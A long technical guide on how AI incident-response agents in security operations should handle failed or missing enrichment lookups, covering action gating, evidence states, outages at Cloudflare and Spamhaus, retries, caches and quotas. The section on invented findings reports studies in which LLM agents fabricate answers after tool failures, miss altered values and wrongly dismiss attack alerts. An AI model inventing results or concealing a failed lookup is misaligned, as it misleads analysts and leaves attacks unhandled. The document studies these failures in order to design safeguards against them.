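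Automatic expiry is often proposed for blocking an address, for example with a block that lapses after 15 minutes. It helps less than it appears to. Suppose a wrong block costs w dollars an hour, a correct one prevents d dollars of damage an hour, and the block lasts t hours. Then W is wt and D is dt, so the threshold for acting is:

wt / (wt + dt) = w / (w + d)

A shorter block puts less money at risk, but the duration cancels out when deciding whether the block is worth that risk. If a block is not worth the risk for five hours, it is not worth it for 15 minutes either.

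An expiry time changes the decision to block an address when the harm from a wrong block grows faster over time than the benefit of a correct one. In a hypothetical case, the address may belong to the company's payroll supplier. The payroll software retries a failed connection for an hour, so a wrong 15-minute block costs $100 in staff time. A wrong five-hour block makes the company miss the payment deadline, which costs $50,000. If the address belongs to an attacker, blocking it prevents $1,000 of damage every 15 minutes, or $20,000 over five hours.

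| Length of block | W (dollars) | D (dollars) | Threshold | Decision at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100 | 1,000 | 0.09 | Block the address |
| 5 hours | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.71 | Wait |

The agent can apply the short block on evidence too weak to justify the five-hour one. It must not renew the short block indefinitely, because 20 renewals in a row would keep it in place for more than five hours. The action gate should count renewals, and the firewall should run the timer so that the block expires even if the agent crashes.

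When a block expires, a real attacker can also reconnect. Criminals take an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine they enter, according to a CrowdStrike figure cited by e2e-assure, a security monitoring company. A fifteen-minute block helps against such an attacker only if a person reviews the case or the missing data source returns before the block expires.

Reducing the scope of an action limits the harm from a mistake, even if the action has no deadline. If the agent quarantines a suspicious file on one machine and the file turns out to be part of the accounting software, one clerk loses access to it, whereas quarantining every copy could stop the whole department's work. If asset records are missing, the agent doesn't know what that one machine does, so reducing the scope doesn't help and the action remains blocked.

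### Three schemes for granting authority

Several published schemes already set an agent's authority by type of action. They differ mainly in the criteria they use to classify actions, and only one directly covers missing evidence.

Zeltser's matrix has one row for each security workflow in which a mistake could be harmful or hard to reverse. It divides actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class one of five levels of autonomy. At the "Supervised" level, a person approves each action before it takes effect, and at the "Conditional" level, the agent acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions. Agents gain autonomy by performing well and can lose it, for instance after removing two legitimate emails in a quarter.

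Zeltser's summary gives no rule for a failed lookup, and the events it lists as grounds for reducing autonomy concern the agent's record and changes to its model. A designer could add outages to that list. For example, workstation isolation might normally be "Conditional" but drop to "Supervised" whenever the asset inventory is down. This would implement the split design as a temporary change of level. The five classes also settle how to treat the uploaded spreadsheet. The upload is closer to a "send" than to a "read" because it cannot be undone.

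Permit.io sorts tools into four tiers. T0 covers reading, T1 diagnosis and testing, T2 tickets and draft changes, and T3 changes such as restarts, deletions and new permissions. The decision on each call also depends on the agent's identity, the person it is working for, its declared intent and the environment the call would affect. In the sample policy, a T3 change to a production system needs a change ticket and approval from an incident commander or the service's owner, who must have completed a multi-factor login within the past 15 minutes.

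That policy doesn't check whether a data source is working, but it denies by default, so some missing data would make it fail closed. If the asset inventory supplied the environment and returned a blank, no rule would match, and the policy would refuse the request. It would refuse even a request to read logs, which would stop the investigation. Threat intelligence is not an input, so losing it would not change the policy's decisions.

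Under the tiers, a low-trust agent can read production data but cannot draft a ticket about it. If it cannot finish a case during an outage, it may have no way to pass on what it found. Every agent that can investigate should also be able to create tickets, even if those tickets go to a queue that a person reviews.

e2e-assure's "bounded autonomy" also sets authority by class of action. Its agent gathers evidence without approval and can usually quarantine a single workstation with a notification. A person must approve isolating a domain controller or disabling a privileged account. The company sets each class by its reversibility, how far a mistake would spread, and how easily someone can verify the evidence.

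The last criterion is the most relevant to missing data. The agent must cite the events behind any conclusion that leads to an action. Ordinary software then retrieves those events from the company's log system and checks that they support the conclusion. If the check fails, the conclusion is not passed on. The agent must also declare any incomplete evidence.

This control would catch an event the agent invented, but it might not catch missing data. An agent could cite three genuine signs of malware, pass the check, and never mention that the asset lookup had timed out. The control needs a separate list of required lookups so that software can detect missing data the agent doesn't mention.

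An outage also slows human approval. At e2e-assure, the most damaging actions wait for a person to approve them, but the company says this takes one click because the agent has fully prepared the case. When a data source is missing, the case is incomplete, and the analyst has to find the missing fact before approving.

Two of the schemes include time limits, but neither limit undoes an action. In Zeltser's scheme, the agent's authority lapses on a date that the leader sets. In Permit.io's, a 15-minute limit applies to the approver's login. An organisation that adopts either scheme still has to decide how long each block or account lock should last.

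### Industrial systems

In a factory or a power station, a wrong response can injure people. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Revision 3; Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It warns that incident response may involve process shutdowns or communication disconnects that affect operations. GuidePoint Security's *Why OT Incident Response Fails When You Apply IT Rules* adds that disconnecting a system that controls a physical process can trigger an uncontrolled shutdown, which may damage equipment or release hazardous materials.

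The table's rules for an office network therefore don't apply to an industrial plant. Stouffer and colleagues recommend setting malware protection tools to limit their effect on the plant, for example by notifying staff rather than quarantining files. An agent that quarantines a file on one office machine might only report such a file in a plant.

Even an asset record may not be enough. It can show that a computer controls a pump, but the harm from isolating that computer depends on what the pump is doing at the time. The agent would also need live information about the process, which usually the operators are the ones who understand. The records also have to distinguish machines that look alike. The guide includes ordinary Windows computers among the workstations that engineers use in plants, so an agent that sees only "Windows workstation" could apply the office rule to one of them.

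"Fail closed" is also a risky phrase here because it could mean stopping the agent, which may be safe for the plant, or stopping the equipment, which may not be. In discussing NIST's fail-in-known-state control, the guide warns that a valve failing in the closed position may interfere with cooling. It says that fail-safe states should account for human safety, physical systems and the environment.

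*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC that NSA (2025) announced in December, says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology environments. It also recommends involving operators in critical decisions and designing AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations.

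The dependence test leads to a similar rule. If a wrong isolation could kill someone, W may be so large that no threat intelligence result would justify letting the agent act alone. The action then does not depend on that source, and the agent should have no authority to take it whether or not the source is working. The agent can still read exported logs and alert the operators.

Waiting for an operator can also be dangerous, because an attacker who controls the equipment may cause the same injuries. Stouffer and colleagues note that many sites are remote and not continually staffed, and suggest that designers may need to include remote shutdowns or disconnects to limit the damage until people arrive. Such a shutdown must stop the process safely, so plant engineers should design it and operators should decide when to use it.

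## Detecting and recording that enrichment is missing

The action gate can apply the rules for missing data only if that data is marked as missing. A failed lookup often reaches the agent as an ordinary value, such as a zero or an empty list. The agent's software should therefore store each lookup's answer with an *evidence state*, a label saying whether the lookup succeeded, found nothing, failed or returned old data. The wrapper, which is the code that connects the agent to each source, should set the label because it receives error codes and response times that may never be passed to the language model.

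### Eight evidence states

| State | What happened | Does it count as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | The source returned current data | Yes |
| Nothing found | The source searched and has no record | Yes, though often weak |
| Stale answer | The data has passed its expiry time | Yes for investigation; for remediation, only if newer data could not change the decision |
| Partial answer | The source returned some of the data, such as the first page of a login history | Only the part that arrived |
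| Timeout | No answer arrived within the time limit | No |
| Quota exceeded | The source refused because the account had used up its allowance | No |
| Error | The source or the connection reported a fault, such as an invalid password | No |
| Malformed or implausible answer | The data has the wrong form or an impossible value | No |

In the accounts-department case, the wrapper might store these three records:

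| Source | Subject | Time | State | Value | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset inventory | The clerk's machine | 22:04:06 | Fresh answer | Ordinary workstation | 22:04 the next day |
| Threat intelligence | A downloaded file | 22:04:07 | Nothing found | No reports | 02:04 |
| Threat intelligence | The unfamiliar address | 22:04:12 | Timeout | (blank) | (blank) |

After a failed lookup, the value must stay blank. If the wrapper fills in a default such as "0" or "clean", no later step can distinguish the default from a real result. The action gate should also check the state before it uses the value.

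"Nothing found" is evidence against an attack because it is more common in harmless cases than in attacks. In the two-machine example, that answer lowered the probability of an attack from 0.6 to 0.38. A timeout is normally about as likely in either case, so the probability stays at 0.6. If an action's threshold is 0.5, the agent should act after a timeout, but it will wait if the wrapper records the timeout as "nothing found".

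The mistake also distorts later measurements. Suppose one lookup in five fails and the wrapper labels every failure "nothing found". Out of 1,000 alerts, about 702 would have that label, and 312 of those (44%) would be attacks. Without the mislabeled failures, the share would be 38%. Analysts who checked past cases would therefore think the service less reliable than it is.

A failed lookup can be evidence of an attack, because an attacker may have caused the failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how often attackers cause such failures, which designers rarely have the data to estimate. A sensible policy is therefore for the agent to leave its estimated probability of an attack unchanged and tell an analyst about the outage.

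### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, and its Bot Management product scores each request by how likely it is that a person, rather than a program, sent it. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* gives the scale as 1 to 99, where 1 means almost certainly automated and 2 to 29 means likely automated. Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores.

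In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused duplicate rows in the results of a query used to build a file listing the traits Cloudflare's scoring model examines. The duplicates pushed the file past the 200-trait limit in the software that handles customers' traffic.

Cloudflare was running two versions of that software. The newer version crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. According to Cloudflare, customers with rules to block bots "would have seen large numbers of false positives", while customers whose rules did not use the score saw no impact.

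Cloudflare lists a score of zero as "Not computed" and warns that it does not mean a request is safe or human. A missing score can block everyone or nobody, depending on how the customer wrote the rule. The post-mortem doesn't quote any customer's rule, but one that blocks every score below 30 would also block a zero, while one that blocks scores from 1 to 29 would let the same request through, even if it came from a bot. A range check would have caught the problem, since Cloudflare's reference page for the field, *cf.bot_management.score*, also gives the range as 1 to 99.

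Cloudflare considered the older version's failure less serious, which is reasonable for a company whose main job is to deliver traffic. For an incident-response agent, the silent zero would be more dangerous than the crash, because a wrapper can easily recognise an error page, while a zero looks like a very strong sign of a bot.

The fault was also hard to diagnose. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced the bad version, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time. An agent should therefore rely mainly on its own lookups to judge a source, and treat the provider's status page as supplementary.

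Cloudflare's email filter temporarily lost access to a source of IP reputation data. Mail delivery continued, but the filter detected spam less accurately, and some checks for newly created domains did not trigger. Cloudflare observed no critical impact on customers. The filter had failed open, and a message that missed a check because of the outage would look the same as one that had passed it.

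### Error codes that look like listings

The Spamhaus Project publishes lists of internet addresses associated with spam. Mail servers query them through the domain name system (DNS), which normally translates website names into addresses. To check the address 192.168.1.1, a server looks up the name 1.1.168.192.zen.spamhaus.org. The server receives a code that looks like an internet address if the address is listed, or a reply that the name doesn't exist if it isn't.

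Spamhaus may refuse queries that arrive through public DNS servers. It used to refuse them by replying "name does not exist", the same reply it gives for an unlisted address. Spamhaus says many users did not know their email was unprotected. Spamhaus (2019) therefore announced separate error codes, including 127.255.255.254 for a query through a public server and 127.255.255.255 for too many queries. Spamhaus explains in a later notice that another code means the user has mistyped the name of the list.

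The new codes created the opposite risk, because some software treats any code as a listing and would reject all mail once it started receiving errors. Spamhaus warned about this and said that software that didn't distinguish the codes was already out of date.

The explicit codes are still an improvement because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued, people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful admissions. Mistaking an error code for a listing is more serious for an agent, which might then block every address it looks up, including those of the company's suppliers. The agent's wrapper should accept only the codes it knows and label any other code as malformed.

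A known-answer test can detect both mistakes. By convention, DNS blocklists include the test address 127.0.0.2 and exclude 127.0.0.1. The wrapper can look up both regularly and mark the source as failing if either result is wrong. This test would have caught the old silent refusals, because 127.0.0.2 would have appeared unlisted.

### Playbooks with only two branches

Suppose a playbook in Splunk SOAR, which runs response playbooks, looks up a file on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many scanners. If at least one scanner flags the file as malicious, the playbook quarantines it. Otherwise, it closes the alert. When VirusTotal does not respond, the count of malicious verdicts is null, meaning it has no value. Null does not meet the "at least one" condition, so the playbook closes the alert.

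The playbook needs a third branch that sends a null result to a person. According to Splunk's *Use decisions to send artifacts to a specific downstream action*, a playbook run fails if none of a decision's conditions are met. A playbook with branches for "one or more" and "exactly zero" but no "otherwise" branch would fail at a null. Failing is better than closing the alert, but nobody would receive the findings so far.

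An empty result may also be a genuine answer. In the Splunk forum post *Validating data of an action inside a decision?*, CS_ describes a machine lookup that succeeds but returns an empty list, and considers ending the playbook when that happens. This would prevent later steps from running without the data they need. But if the inventory is working and has no record of a machine, that is useful to know, because an unregistered machine may deserve a closer look.

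Some failures leave text in a field in place of the expected value. *How to Use ifThenElse in Expression Builder* (shubham8agar, 2025) reports that when an action failed in Google's response software, the output contained the formula for fetching the result. A check that only rejects empty fields would accept this text, so the wrapper has to check that a count is a number and that an address is in a valid format.

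VirusTotal's error codes give a wrapper most of the information it needs. According to VirusTotal's documentation, the service returns 404 if it has no record of an item, 429 if the user has exceeded a quota, 503 for a temporary fault and 504 if the operation took too long. Under web conventions, 404 is in the range for errors, so a wrapper that treats the whole range as failures would discard a valid "nothing found" result.

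According to VirusTotal, the previous version of its API signalled an exceeded rate limit with HTTP status code 204, which is in the success range. A program that checked only for success could mistake the refusal for an empty result.

Even a correct 404 can be misleading. In one documentation example, a nonsense identifier produces a "not found" error, so if a bug garbled every identifier the agent sent, every file would appear unreported. A known-answer test with a file that VirusTotal certainly lists would expose the bug.

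### "Unknown" scores and tool errors

Palo Alto Networks' Cortex products have a separate score for missing verdicts. The company's *Reputation and DBot score* defines 0 as unknown, 1 as benign, 2 as suspicious and 3 as malicious. A playbook that closes alerts only on a score of 1 will therefore leave an alert about an unknown address open.

In the documentation, "Unknown" means either that the vendor rated the item as unknown or that the vendor returned nothing. Palo Alto Networks' *Reputation and DBotScore*, the equivalent page for its XSOAR product, tells developers to add the message "No results found" in the second case. Neither page explains how to score a failed lookup. If a developer also uses 0 for timeouts, the playbook cannot distinguish them from real answers, so Cortex users still need to record an evidence state alongside the score.

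Combining scores can also hide missing data. Suppose one vendor rates an address 3 and two others return 0 because they have no rating for it. A simple average would be 1, which means benign. Palo Alto Networks' *DBotAverageScore* script avoids this by ignoring zeros, so it returns 3. But that score doesn't show that only one of the three vendors rated the address.

Many agents call their sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The July 2026 version, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines two kinds of error:

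- A *tool execution error* covers problems such as a failed call to an outside service. It arrives as a normal result with a field named "isError" set to true. The client, the program that connects the model to the tools, should pass this error to the model.
- A *protocol error* covers problems such as an unknown tool, a badly formed request or a server fault. It arrives as a separate error message, which the client may pass to the model but doesn't have to.

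Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". The model could then finish its investigation with no sign that a lookup failed, so the wrapper should record protocol errors itself. It should also record the errors the model does receive, because the model may misinterpret them.

The "isError" field has only two values, so it cannot distinguish a timeout from an exhausted quota. It also relies on the tool's developer to report errors. If a tool catches its own timeout and returns an empty list, the field will be false. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) partly solves this with output schemas, which specify the form a tool's results must take. If a tool has a schema, servers must follow it, and MCP advises clients to check that they do. A designer could write a schema that requires every result to include a state, a time and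 an expiry, so that an empty list alone would fail the check.

### Timeouts and retries

A *timeout* also means the limit on how long the agent waits for an answer. If the limit is too short, the wrapper discards slow answers, and if it is too long, the investigation stalls. Designers can base the limit on how quickly the source normally responds. For example, if 99% of answers arrive within two seconds, a five-second limit will lose very few.

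Many faults last only a few seconds, so the wrapper should retry after a timeout or a temporary server fault before it records a failure. Retrying won't fix a wrong password, and a "nothing found" result needs no retry because it is already an answer.

The delay between attempts should grow each time to give the service time to recover. Adding a small random amount to each delay stops many agents from retrying at the same moment. With three attempts, a five-second timeout on each, and delays of about one and two seconds between them, the agent gives up after about 18 seconds.

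Retrying each lookup can also triple the requests to an already degraded service if the agent makes three attempts. On 18 November, after Cloudflare had restored its scoring file, retries and a backlog of login attempts slowed its customer dashboard. Cloudflare had to add capacity to restore it.

If the source has refused a request because of a quota, retrying immediately can use up more of the quota. PublicWWW, a search engine for website source code, allows ten requests per minute and counts most refused requests towards that limit, according to its *Quotas and rate limits*. The refusal includes the number of seconds until the next request can succeed, and the agent should wait that long. VirusTotal's *How can I have access to a higher quota?* suggests waiting 30 to 60 seconds and limiting the number of retries. That works for a per-minute limit but not once the daily quota has run out.

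### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is code that stops calling a service after repeated failures, such as five in a row. Each new lookup then fails immediately, and the wrapper records the reason. After a minute, the breaker lets one trial request through, and if that succeeds, normal calls resume. Suppose an agent handles 200 alerts one at a time during an outage, and each alert needs one lookup that takes 18 seconds to fail. The agent would spend an hour waiting without a breaker, but with one it waits the full 18 seconds only for the first five lookups and the occasional trial request.

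The usual names for a breaker's states conflict with the terms "fail open" and "fail closed". As in an electrical circuit, an "open" breaker stops requests and a "closed" one lets them through. An engineer who sees "circuit open" on a dashboard could think lookups are working. Labels such as "tripped" and "normal" are clearer.

One successful trial is weak evidence of recovery. In the Cloudflare outage, the network alternated between working and failing as good and bad files arrived at five-minute intervals, so a breaker that reset after one success could have switched back and forth with it. A designer could require successes over 15 minutes before the action gate relies on the source again, but dependent actions would then remain blocked for 15 minutes after a real recovery.

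A breaker also counts only failures that the wrapper detects. Cloudflare's older software returned a score for every request, so a breaker that counted errors and timeouts would not have tripped. The wrapper can look for suspicious patterns too, such as long runs of empty results. In the two-machine example, about 63% of lookups find nothing, so ten empty results in a row would occur by chance about once in 100 sets of ten, and twenty in a row about once in 11,000 sets of twenty.

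Twenty empty results in a row would be a reasonable trigger, but only if they concern different addresses, because one incident can produce hundreds of alerts about a single address. Even different addresses may be related, for instance if an attacker has just rented all of them and nobody has reported them yet, so the wrapper should run a known-answer test before it trips the breaker.

### Cached answers and expiry

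A cache is a local store of earlier answers. It reduces the number of lookups and gives the agent something to work with during an outage. Each answer needs an expiry time suited to how quickly the facts change. The following times are illustrative:

| Data | Expires after | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A report that a file is malicious | 30 days | The file behind a given hash never changes, and scanners seldom withdraw a well-supported verdict |
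| No report on a file | 4 hours | Scanners may soon recognise new malware |
| Reports on an internet address | 1 day | Addresses change hands |
| A machine's owner and purpose | 1 day | Changes are rare, but a mistake can be expensive |
| An account's privileges | 15 minutes | An attacker or an administrator may change them during an incident |
| Permission to read a mailbox | At once | The agent needs a current answer before each read |

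The wrapper usually has to add these times itself. In the Model Context Protocol's examples, the list of available tools has a five-minute lifetime, but the results of individual tool calls have none.

An expired answer is still useful if the record labels it as stale. Cloudflare adopted a similar approach, which it calls "fail stale", after its outages. It says its systems now use the last configuration known to work if they can't read a new one. If no old version is available, each system fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management, for example, would fail open so that customers' traffic continued.

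An agent can't apply that approach to every decision. Cloudflare can still score new requests with an old scoring file, perhaps slightly less accurately, but an old asset record may be completely wrong about the machine. A stale record that lists a machine as the payments server is still a good reason not to isolate it. If the record lists the machine as an ordinary workstation, the agent should not isolate it on that basis, because somebody may have since moved the payroll software onto it.

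The cache must not store failures as answers. If the wrapper saves a timeout as an empty list that expires after a day, a five-minute outage leaves the agent without data on that address for a day, because the agent will not query the source again until the entry expires.

### How a large incident can exhaust a quota

VirusTotal's *Public vs Premium API* lists limits of 500 requests a day and four a minute for free accounts. Suppose an agent makes five lookups for each alert, covering an IP address, a domain, a URL and two files. The daily quota then covers 100 alerts. The per-minute limit allows one alert every 75 seconds, and at that rate the agent uses up the daily quota in two hours and five minutes.

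If malware spreads to 120 machines within half an hour, the agent needs 600 lookups. It uses up its quota after 100 machines, and the other 20 have to wait until VirusTotal resets the quota at midnight UTC. VirusTotal is working normally, but the agent's own lookups have left it without enrichment data when it needs that data most.

A company shouldn't build its agent on a free VirusTotal account, because VirusTotal prohibits using these accounts in commercial products and in business workflows that don't contribute new files. It also forbids users to register several accounts to get around the limits. The limits on paid accounts depend on the licence, but dividing the quota by the number of lookups per alert still gives the number of alerts the agent can enrich. Some quotas are monthly. VirusTotal's *How consumption quotas are handled* says that these reset on the first of the month, so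 an agent that uses up its allowance on the 20th could lose the source for more than a week.

Caching helps most when the alerts have a common cause. If all 120 machines contacted the same address and domain, opened the same link and received the same first file, the agent needs four shared lookups and one separate lookup per machine. Those 124 requests take 31 minutes at four a minute. The wrapper must also combine identical requests that are still pending, or the first burst of alerts will trigger many duplicate lookups before any results are cached.

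The agent can also use its quota for requests whose answers could change a decision. In the two-machine example, an answer could change the decision about the payments server but not the one about the workstation. A designer could reserve 100 of the 500 daily requests for dependent actions so that routine workstation alerts can't use them up.

Some services report how much of the quota is left. The example response in *Rate Limiting*, from OPSWAT, a security company that sells reputation data, includes the daily limit, the number of requests remaining and the time until the quota resets. The wrapper can use these figures to warn analysts before the quota runs out. It should also count requests from other users of the account. PublicWWW, for example, applies one limit to both ordinary requests and those that arrive through MCP, so an analyst's script and an agent on the same account would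 use up the same quota.

Known-answer tests also count against the quota. A test every 15 minutes would use 96 of the 500 daily requests. Hourly tests would use only 24, but a silent failure could then go undetected for up to an hour.

An attacker who knows about the quota could exhaust it, for example by making one infected machine contact hundreds of different addresses. The cache would not help, because every address would be new. A limit on lookups per machine would restrict how much of the quota the infected machine could use, and the reserved requests would still be available for the payments server.

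## Continuing the investigation without the source

When the wrapper records a failed lookup, the agent still has most of its sources. It can read the company's own records, query a different service or ask a narrower question. It should work out which decisions depended on the missing answer, and stop investigating within a set time so that a person receives the case while it is still urgent.

### The accounts-department case without the lookup

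At 22:04 the threat-intelligence service times out on the unfamiliar address. Suppose both the clerk's workstation and the payments server have contacted it, and local evidence gives a 0.6 probability of an attack on each, as in the two-machine example. The agent isolates the workstation at once and can still read its records through the security console. Isolating the server depends on the missing answer, so the action gate blocks that step and the agent continues investigating.

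The agent starts with local telemetry, the records that the company's own machines and network produce. These show what the two machines did, but not whether anyone else has reported the address. A file that the clerk had downloaded opened the workstation's connection, and the payroll software opened the server's. The software may have connected to the address because the supplier moved its website or because an attacker tampered with it, so the server's probability stays at 0.6.

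Endpoint records are usually the best place to look. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generated logs for reconstructions of reported attacks and then removed whole log sources. In the ten reconstructions in their main tests, endpoint records alone were enough to establish 85.3% of the attackers' actions, compared with 37.3% for network records alone.

The agent then narrows the question. It needs outside reports to tell whether an address is malicious, but it can check whether the server sent that address an unusual amount of data using only the company's network records. Suppose the records show a two-second connection that carried too little data to establish whether the address is malicious. The agent should record this result as the answer to the narrower question. Otherwise, an analyst could take "no unusual transfer" to mean that the address is harmless.

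Next, the agent queries a smaller threat-intelligence service. This service reports a hit in 30% of attacks, half the rate of the usual service, and in 3% of harmless cases. The table shows how each possible answer would affect the decision about the server, which has an isolation threshold of 0.89. The table assumes that the two services collect their reports independently.

| Evidence about the address | Probability of an attack | Decision about the server |
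|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 0.60 | Wait |
| Smaller service reports a hit | 0.94 | Isolate |
| Smaller service finds nothing | 0.52 | Wait |
| Smaller service finds nothing, then the usual service reports a hit | 0.96 | Isolate |
| Neither service finds anything | 0.31 | Wait |

A hit from the smaller service would justify isolating the server. The designers should decide beforehand whether the action gate accepts that service as a substitute, because the model shouldn't make that choice during an outage. In this case, the smaller service finds nothing. The agent can now report that the missing answer from the usual service would justify isolation only if it were a hit.

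At this point the agent should stop. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that gathers context about an alert before an engineer sees it, typically within about two minutes. With a two-minute limit, the agent would hand the server's case to an analyst at 22:06.

### Invented findings

An agent that lacks an answer may make one up. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server. Each test run included one of nine kinds of deliberate fault, and every task was designed so that the agent had another route to the answer.

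Across 2,100 such runs, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%. In the rest, they reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. DeepSeek-V4 did best, answering correctly in 67.6% of runs and inventing answers in 5.5%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did worst, with 18.9% correct and 25.9% invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, at 62.9%, but invented answers in 19.0% of runs.

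How often models invented information depended more on the kind of fault than on the choice of model. The table gives the results for the faults most similar to an enrichment outage.

| Fault | Correct | Invented | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
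| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the real figure was $48,750. A security agent that received only the first page of a login history could wrongly conclude that a user had never logged in from abroad.

Kaynar and colleagues also kept the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. The agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, about 20% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The lower rate after a clear failure message than after partial data supports the use of evidence states, but the remaining 16.0% shows that a clear message is not enough by itself.

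Agents have trouble noticing wrong values in the right format. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, a single tool call failed with an error or returned a subtly altered value. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but only 58.8% of those with an altered value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. Kraishan did not measure how often the agents invented answers.

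Instructions to the model had little effect in either experiment. Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, which lowered the overall rate of invention from 17.3% to 13.7%. The rate for partial data did not improve, because a model can't report a gap it hasn't detected. Kraishan told two models to check every result, but they detected altered values no more often than before.

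Checks outside the agent worked better. Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model to supervise the agent and code that rejected an answer if none of its main values appeared in any tool's output. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and invented ones fell to 10.8%. With partial data, however, the agents still invented answers in 32.1% of runs. A total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received, so the code did not reject it. An incident-response agent's software should therefore check that the evidence behind each finding exists and is complete.

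The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, invented answers rose to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same families. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model sold as a reasoning model will handle an outage better.

### Endless retries and early surrender

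After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They usually changed the request each time, and made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. A rule against repeating the same request would therefore miss most of these loops, so the wrapper should count every call to the failed source, even if the request changes.

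Retrying helps with only some faults. In *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), a set of simulated tool failures, simple repair routines recovered from about half of the timeouts but completed none of the tasks with rate limits or authorization failures.

Models can also give up too soon. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models on errors that required either repeating the call, correcting it, or stopping and telling the user. After a temporary error, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

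Woo and colleagues then had software add a user message to the conversation that described the failure and gave the right next step. On one public benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which include altered values that produce no error message. Deleting the failed call from the conversation made Llama models much worse at stopping when they should.

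After the last retry fails, the wrapper in an incident-response agent should tell the model that the lookup has failed, that it should not try again, and which finding is now missing. The failed call should stay in the conversation. Ordinary code should also enforce limits on time and total lookups, because Kraishan's agents reached their cap of 15 calls in 23.2% of trials even when no tool had failed.

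### False confidence in security investigations

There seems to be no published experiment that makes an enrichment source fail during a security investigation. The closest is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), which replayed four days of recorded network activity, including an attack, through a working log-search system. GPT-4.1 investigated 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, using five ways of organising the investigation. Even the best one dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

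Many of these mistakes occurred when searches returned nothing. An agent that chose each search based on the previous result dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search returned some. The difference may be partly because some alerts were harder to investigate. But the searches had worked, so the agents were misjudging genuine "nothing found" results. If a timeout reached them as an empty list, they would probably make the same mistake with even less justification.

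Asking the model to review its own decisions made it less accurate. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent challenges another's conclusion and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation is sufficiently complete. This system dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the original methods. They designed it after studying mistakes on the same alerts, so it may do worse on others. Still, the result supports the rule that a failed lookup must never count as a reason to close an alert.

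Agents can also overlook evidence that is still available. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 11 models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attackers' actions that the remaining logs could prove. One agent had a list of the available logs but queried a web log that had been removed. It never found the endpoint records showing that the web server's software had created a suspicious file, although it had found them when all the logs were available.

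The types of mistake in the general experiments probably carry over to security work, but the rates may not. Kaynar and colleagues gave each timeout a 50% chance of clearing on a retry, and Kraishan's faults affected only one call. A real outage can last for hours, and there may be no other way to get the answer, so the experiments probably overstate how often agents would recover from an enrichment outage. Agents could invent results more or less often than they did in the experiments, depending on the model and on how clearly the wrapper reports the failure.

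### Substitutes that share the same data

A second threat-intelligence service may buy its data from the same supplier as the first. If that supplier stops sending updates, both services may keep returning old answers. The two services may also run on the same cloud platform, so one outage could take both offline.

Shared data also makes agreement between services look stronger than it is. In the earlier example where the sign-in logs were also missing, a single hit raised the probability of an attack on the payments server only to 0.69. Suppose the agent queries two substitutes, each as accurate as the usual service, and both report a hit. The probability rises to 0.98 if they collect their reports independently, and the agent should isolate the server. But if both copied the same report, the second hit adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.69 and the server should stay connected.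 Designers should therefore record where each service gets its data and have the agent count copies of the same report once.

### What context and investigation are worth

Elastic, which sells search and security software, reports that adding context raised the share of correct AI verdicts in its own SOC from 60% to 92%, with no change of model. The company gave its agents the investigation guide for each detection rule, personnel data about users, and analysts' reasons for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days.

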